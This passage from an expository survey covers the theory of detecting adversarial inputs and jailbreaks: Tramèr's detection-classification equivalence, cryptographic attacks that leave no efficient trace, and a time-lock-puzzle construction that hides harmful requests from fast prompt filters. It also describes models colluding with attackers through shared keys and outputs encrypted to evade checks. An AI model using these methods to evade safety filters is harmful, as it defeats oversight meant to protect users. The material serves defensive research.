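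The bound becomes useful again if the question is whether anyone searched for the wording. Suppose a model answers 10% of the harmful requests that people write by hand, and an attacker picks one of those answered requests at random. A detector that flags 1% of all handwritten harmful requests has at most a 10% chance of flagging the attacker's choice. A filter could still recognise the dangerous subject, but it would find little sign that the request had been selected.

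An input can also be normal on the one property a detector measures but unusual in other ways. For example, fluent jailbreaks can look normal to a perplexity filter. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 fluent prompts, 346 of which succeeded.

### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

The selection bound doesn't cover methods such as PGD, because an attacked photograph is not a random draw from ordinary photographs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proves a different result for small changes to a given image, linking detectors to classifiers that resist attack.

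Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier that can also reject an image. The detector is robust on a photograph x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either rejects that image or labels it correctly. Under the theorem, anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2. The classifier handles an image x̂ as follows:

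1. It runs the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker changes a photograph x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts x and x is within ε/2 of x̂. If the search finds a different image x′, that image is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is at most ε from x. The detector either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Since it accepted x′, it must have labelled x′ correctly.

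The search makes this classifier too slow to use. If each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture can move up or down by up to four steps, it must search about 10^2,931 images.

The argument comes from error-correcting codes, which protect messages against noise. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that every valid message is 000 or 111. If noise flips one or two of the bits, the receiver gets a string such as 010 and knows that an error has occurred. If noise flipped only one bit, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearest valid message. The original photograph is like a valid message, and the attack is like noise. The code detects up to two errors but corrects only one, just as the detector works at distance ε and the classifier at ε/2.

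The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a defender can build a slow detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image x̂ if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker makes x̂ by moving an image x by up to ε, and the detector accepts x̂. The image halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier labels this halfway image correctly because it is robust around x, and it gives x̂ the same label because the detector would otherwise have rejected x̂, so the label of x̂ is also correct. However, the detector also rejects ordinary photographs around which the classifier is not robust.

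The theorem implies that if every successful attack within ε showed some trace that ordinary photographs almost never show, a detector for that trace would yield a classifier that is robust at ε/2, though it might be very slow. Robust classification is presumably possible, since people easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a trace. But anyone who claims to have found a necessary trace is also claiming to have solved robust classification at half the distance.

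### Twelve implausible detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Some papers reported only error rates, so Tramèr subtracted these from 100% to get a lower bound on robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 detector wrongly rejected up to 20% of ordinary images and missed up to 19% of attacks, and the classifier mislabelled 5% of ordinary images. Its robust accuracy was therefore at least 56% against attacks that could change an image by a total distance of 4.0. The theorem implies that a slow classifier should reach the same accuracy at a distance of 2.0, where the best known classifier reached 10%.

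The table gives results for six of the detectors, from tests that limited the change to each pixel.

| Images | Limit in the detector's test | Accuracy implied at half the limit | Best known classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | half the brightness range | at least 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
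| ImageNet | 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more accurate than any that existed, although none of their papers reported such an advance. The exceptions are the rows with 66% and 30%. Most of the papers had tested only static attacks, which helps to explain the high figures. In one MNIST test, the limit was larger than the typical distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another. The results still implied an accuracy of at least 74%.

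The comparison seems surprising to Tramèr even though the slow classifier has unlimited time, because robust classifiers appear to be short of data, not computing time. Networks trained on adversarial examples can already resist every attack on their CIFAR-10 training pictures, but they do much worse on new pictures. The slow classifier uses no more training data than the detector it comes from.

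Where researchers have mathematical guarantees, the results for correctly classifying attacked inputs and for detecting them match closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4/255, and a detector had 37% against changes of up to 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%.

Classifiers have improved since then, and at least one of the twelve claims may no longer be implausible. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports accuracies between 26% and 64% for robust models on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. One ImageNet detector had implied 68% at a limit of only 1/255, which a current model might well achieve. But the detector in the last row of the table implied 76% at 5/255, well above the 64% that the best model reached at the easier limit of 4/255.

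The theorem depends on a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from one input to another is never more than the total distance going through a third. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, doesn't have this property. The theorem also assumes that each input has one correct label, which makes it hard to apply to chat models.

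### Attacks hidden by encryption

Tramèr's theorem allows for detectors that are far too slow to use. Cryptography gives a way to study the detectors that a defender could run in practice, because an encrypted message can be read in principle but not in any practical amount of time.

Gluch, Turan and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that every learning task has at least one of three things: a defence against adversarial inputs, a watermark based on a hidden backdoor, or a "transferable attack". A transferable attack produces inputs that fool every efficient defender and that no efficient program can tell apart from ordinary ones.

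*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) gives a simple example. Each ordinary input contains a public encryption key, a bit (0 or 1) in plain view, and an encrypted copy of that bit. The correct label is the bit that was encrypted, so a classifier can label every ordinary input correctly by reading the plain bit. The attacker encrypts one random bit and puts an unrelated random bit in plain view, which makes the classifier wrong half the time. A detector would have to read the encrypted bit without the secret key to notice that the two bits differ.

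These attacks do share a property that ordinary inputs lack, because the bits don't match whenever the classifier is wrong. A detector with unlimited time could break the encryption and flag every successful attack. Under the two-set definition, the successful attacks don't overlap with the inputs this detector passes, but they do overlap with the inputs passed by any detector fast enough to use. Whether an attack necessarily leaves a trace can therefore depend on how much computing power the defender has.

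### Answering correctly without detecting the attack

A defender who can't detect an attack may still be able to answer the input correctly. Gluch and Goldwasser call this mitigation and compare it with detection. In their setting, a trainer publishes a model and an attacker responds with an input. A detector must flag the input whenever the published model would answer it wrongly. A mitigator can either flag the input or supply a correct answer of its own.

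For classification, a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. To turn a detector into a mitigator, the defender returns the model's answer if the detector doesn't flag the input and refuses to answer if it does. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender flags the input if the mitigator's answer differs from the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so if the mitigator is correct and the model disagrees, the model is wrong. Both conversions are fast, unlike Tramèr's, because a mitigator may refuse to answer, while Tramèr's classifier must always answer.

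The argument fails for tasks such as writing, where two good answers to the same prompt usually differ. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a task of this kind in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, under standard assumptions about encryption. Each question has a difficulty level k, and a correct answer is a new question at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K examples can answer questions only up to roughly level K.

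The attacker starts with an easy question and keeps giving the model its own answers as new questions. If K is 10,000, the attacker needs at most about 200 rounds to reach a question the model can't answer. They then encrypt this question before sending it, so no efficient detector can tell that it is unusually hard. The encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, so with roughly √K fresh examples, the mitigator can take the hidden calculation far enough to give a correct answer without needing to learn how hard the question was.

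The task is artificial, but it shows that a defender can sometimes defend against an attack that leaves no trace. For a chat model, a defender might be able to produce a safe reply to every prompt without knowing which prompts are attacks.

### Filters and time-lock puzzles

Most companies that filter prompts use a program much smaller than the model it protects, to save time and money. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that an attacker can exploit this difference in size, at least for some models. In their proof, the attacker hides a harmful request inside a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of time to solve.

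The puzzle they use dates from 1996. Its creator multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a random number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder when r, squared t times over, is divided by n. Anyone can find it with t squarings, but each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The creator has a shortcut. Knowing p and q, they can replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder on division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

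Suppose p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts with 2 and has to square ten times, taking the remainder on division by 77 at each step: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. The creator divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16 directly. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody is known to be able to recover them from n.

The attacker also has to make the puzzle look like an ordinary prompt. A language model uses random numbers to choose each word. If two words are equally likely, for example, one random bit decides between them, and a reader who knows the model can recover that bit from the word. In the proof, the attacker replaces the random numbers with the puzzle and a harmful request encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Both look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, so the resulting text looks like any other text from the model.

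The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- **The filter** sees only the prompt and runs much faster than the model. Its designers may have tested the model in advance, but the filter can't inspect the model's internal workings.
- **The model** recovers the hidden numbers from each prompt, solves the puzzle and obeys the request inside. On ordinary prompts it almost always behaves like a normal model. It shares no secret with the attacker.
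- **The ordinary prompts** are varied enough to hide a message in, and a known program can imitate them.
- **The puzzle** really does take about t steps to solve without the secret primes. Cryptographers believe this but have not proved it.

Under these assumptions, any fast filter, including one not yet invented, can hardly tell attacks from ordinary prompts. Its true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by only a small amount, which shrinks as the numbers in the puzzle get larger.

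### How far the filtering result reaches

The attacker in this proof constructs prompts without following gradients or comparing candidates, so the theorem provides no evidence about whether GCG, PGD or any other optimisation-based attack leaves a trace. It shows only that a prompt can succeed against some model without carrying a trace that a fast filter could detect.

The model is also contrived, as Ball and colleagues acknowledge, because its designer built it to solve hidden puzzles. They argue that seemingly artificial weaknesses have mattered before, citing a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency Ethereum that cost over $60 million. Their theorem also matters for regulation, because an outside body that wants one filter for all models can't assume that none of them behaves this way.

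It is less clear how much weaker than the model the filter must be. The formal theorem covers filters that take fewer than about t^c steps, where t is the number of steps the puzzle takes and c is an unspecified number between 0 and 1. If t were 10^12 and c were 1/2, the theorem would cover only filters that take fewer than about a million steps. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, the published version of the work, point out that Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, is much smaller than the leading chat models. But a filter one-tenth or even one-hundredth the size of its model might still be too powerful for the theorem to apply.

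The result may not apply to a filter that can do as much computing as the model, because such a filter could solve the puzzle and read the request. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires about as much computing as the model, as well as access to its internal workings. The theorem doesn't cover detectors that read activations, which in a sense have both, since they monitor the calculation in which the model uncovers the request.

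If the model cooperates with the attacker, even a more powerful filter can fail. The two might share a secret key, or the model might have a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a request to it. In either case, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can recognise the attacks from the prompt alone. A defender who could inspect the model might find the key, but searching billions of parameters for it could be very hard.

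### The trace that every successful attack leaves

A successful attack necessarily leaves a trace in the model's behaviour, because success means the model does what the attacker wanted, even if the input looks ordinary. This holds for the prompts in the time-lock proof, since the model still has to answer the harmful request. A defender can therefore ignore the input and check the model's output.

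This works well when the output is easy to recognise as harmful. For example, an attacker who wants a model to reveal a password must get it to output the password. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) describes jailbreaks whose suffixes consist of invisible characters, so a person can't see any change to the prompt. The replies are still harmful text, and the paper notes that existing output filters can detect them. The hub count in retrieval systems uses the same idea, because it measures how far an item has achieved the attacker's goal.

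The defender has to finish checking the output before it has any effect. *Involuntary Jailbreak* (2025) reports that some chat websites displayed a complete unsafe reply and removed it a few seconds later, by which time a user could have copied it. A service can avoid this by holding back each reply until the check is complete, but this delays replies for everyone. For an agent, the check has to come before the action, since an email or a payment may be impossible to recall.

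An image classifier's output contains too little information to reveal an attack. Checking the label requires a second classifier that the attack doesn't fool, and Tramèr's theorem leads back to the same problem.

A chat model's reply can be similarly hard to judge, as with Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client. They also proved that for any model, there is a modified model and a way of measuring harm such that no efficient filter can tell the modified model's harmful outputs from the original's ordinary ones. This holds even if the filter uses more computing power than the model. The proof hides the harm in a puzzle that takes far longer to solve than the model or the filter can run, so the harm appears only later, in the outside world. The theorem doesn't apply when harm is easy to recognise in the output.

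An attacker can also disguise a recognisable output. Ball and colleagues discuss earlier work by Glukhov and colleagues, in which the model encrypts its answer with a key that only the user has. Alternatively, the user splits a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, as in the hacking tasks described earlier, so a check on any one answer may find nothing wrong.

The selection bound also applies to output checks, with p as the share of ordinary inputs that lead to the target behaviour. If the target is working instructions for a weapon, p is close to zero because ordinary questions almost never lead a model to write them. The bound then sets no useful limit, and a good check could catch nearly every attack. But suppose an attacker wants a shopping assistant to recommend a particular supplier, which it already does for 20% of ordinary requests. If the attacker picks one of those requests,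 no check with a false positive rate of 1% can catch the attack more than 5% of the time.
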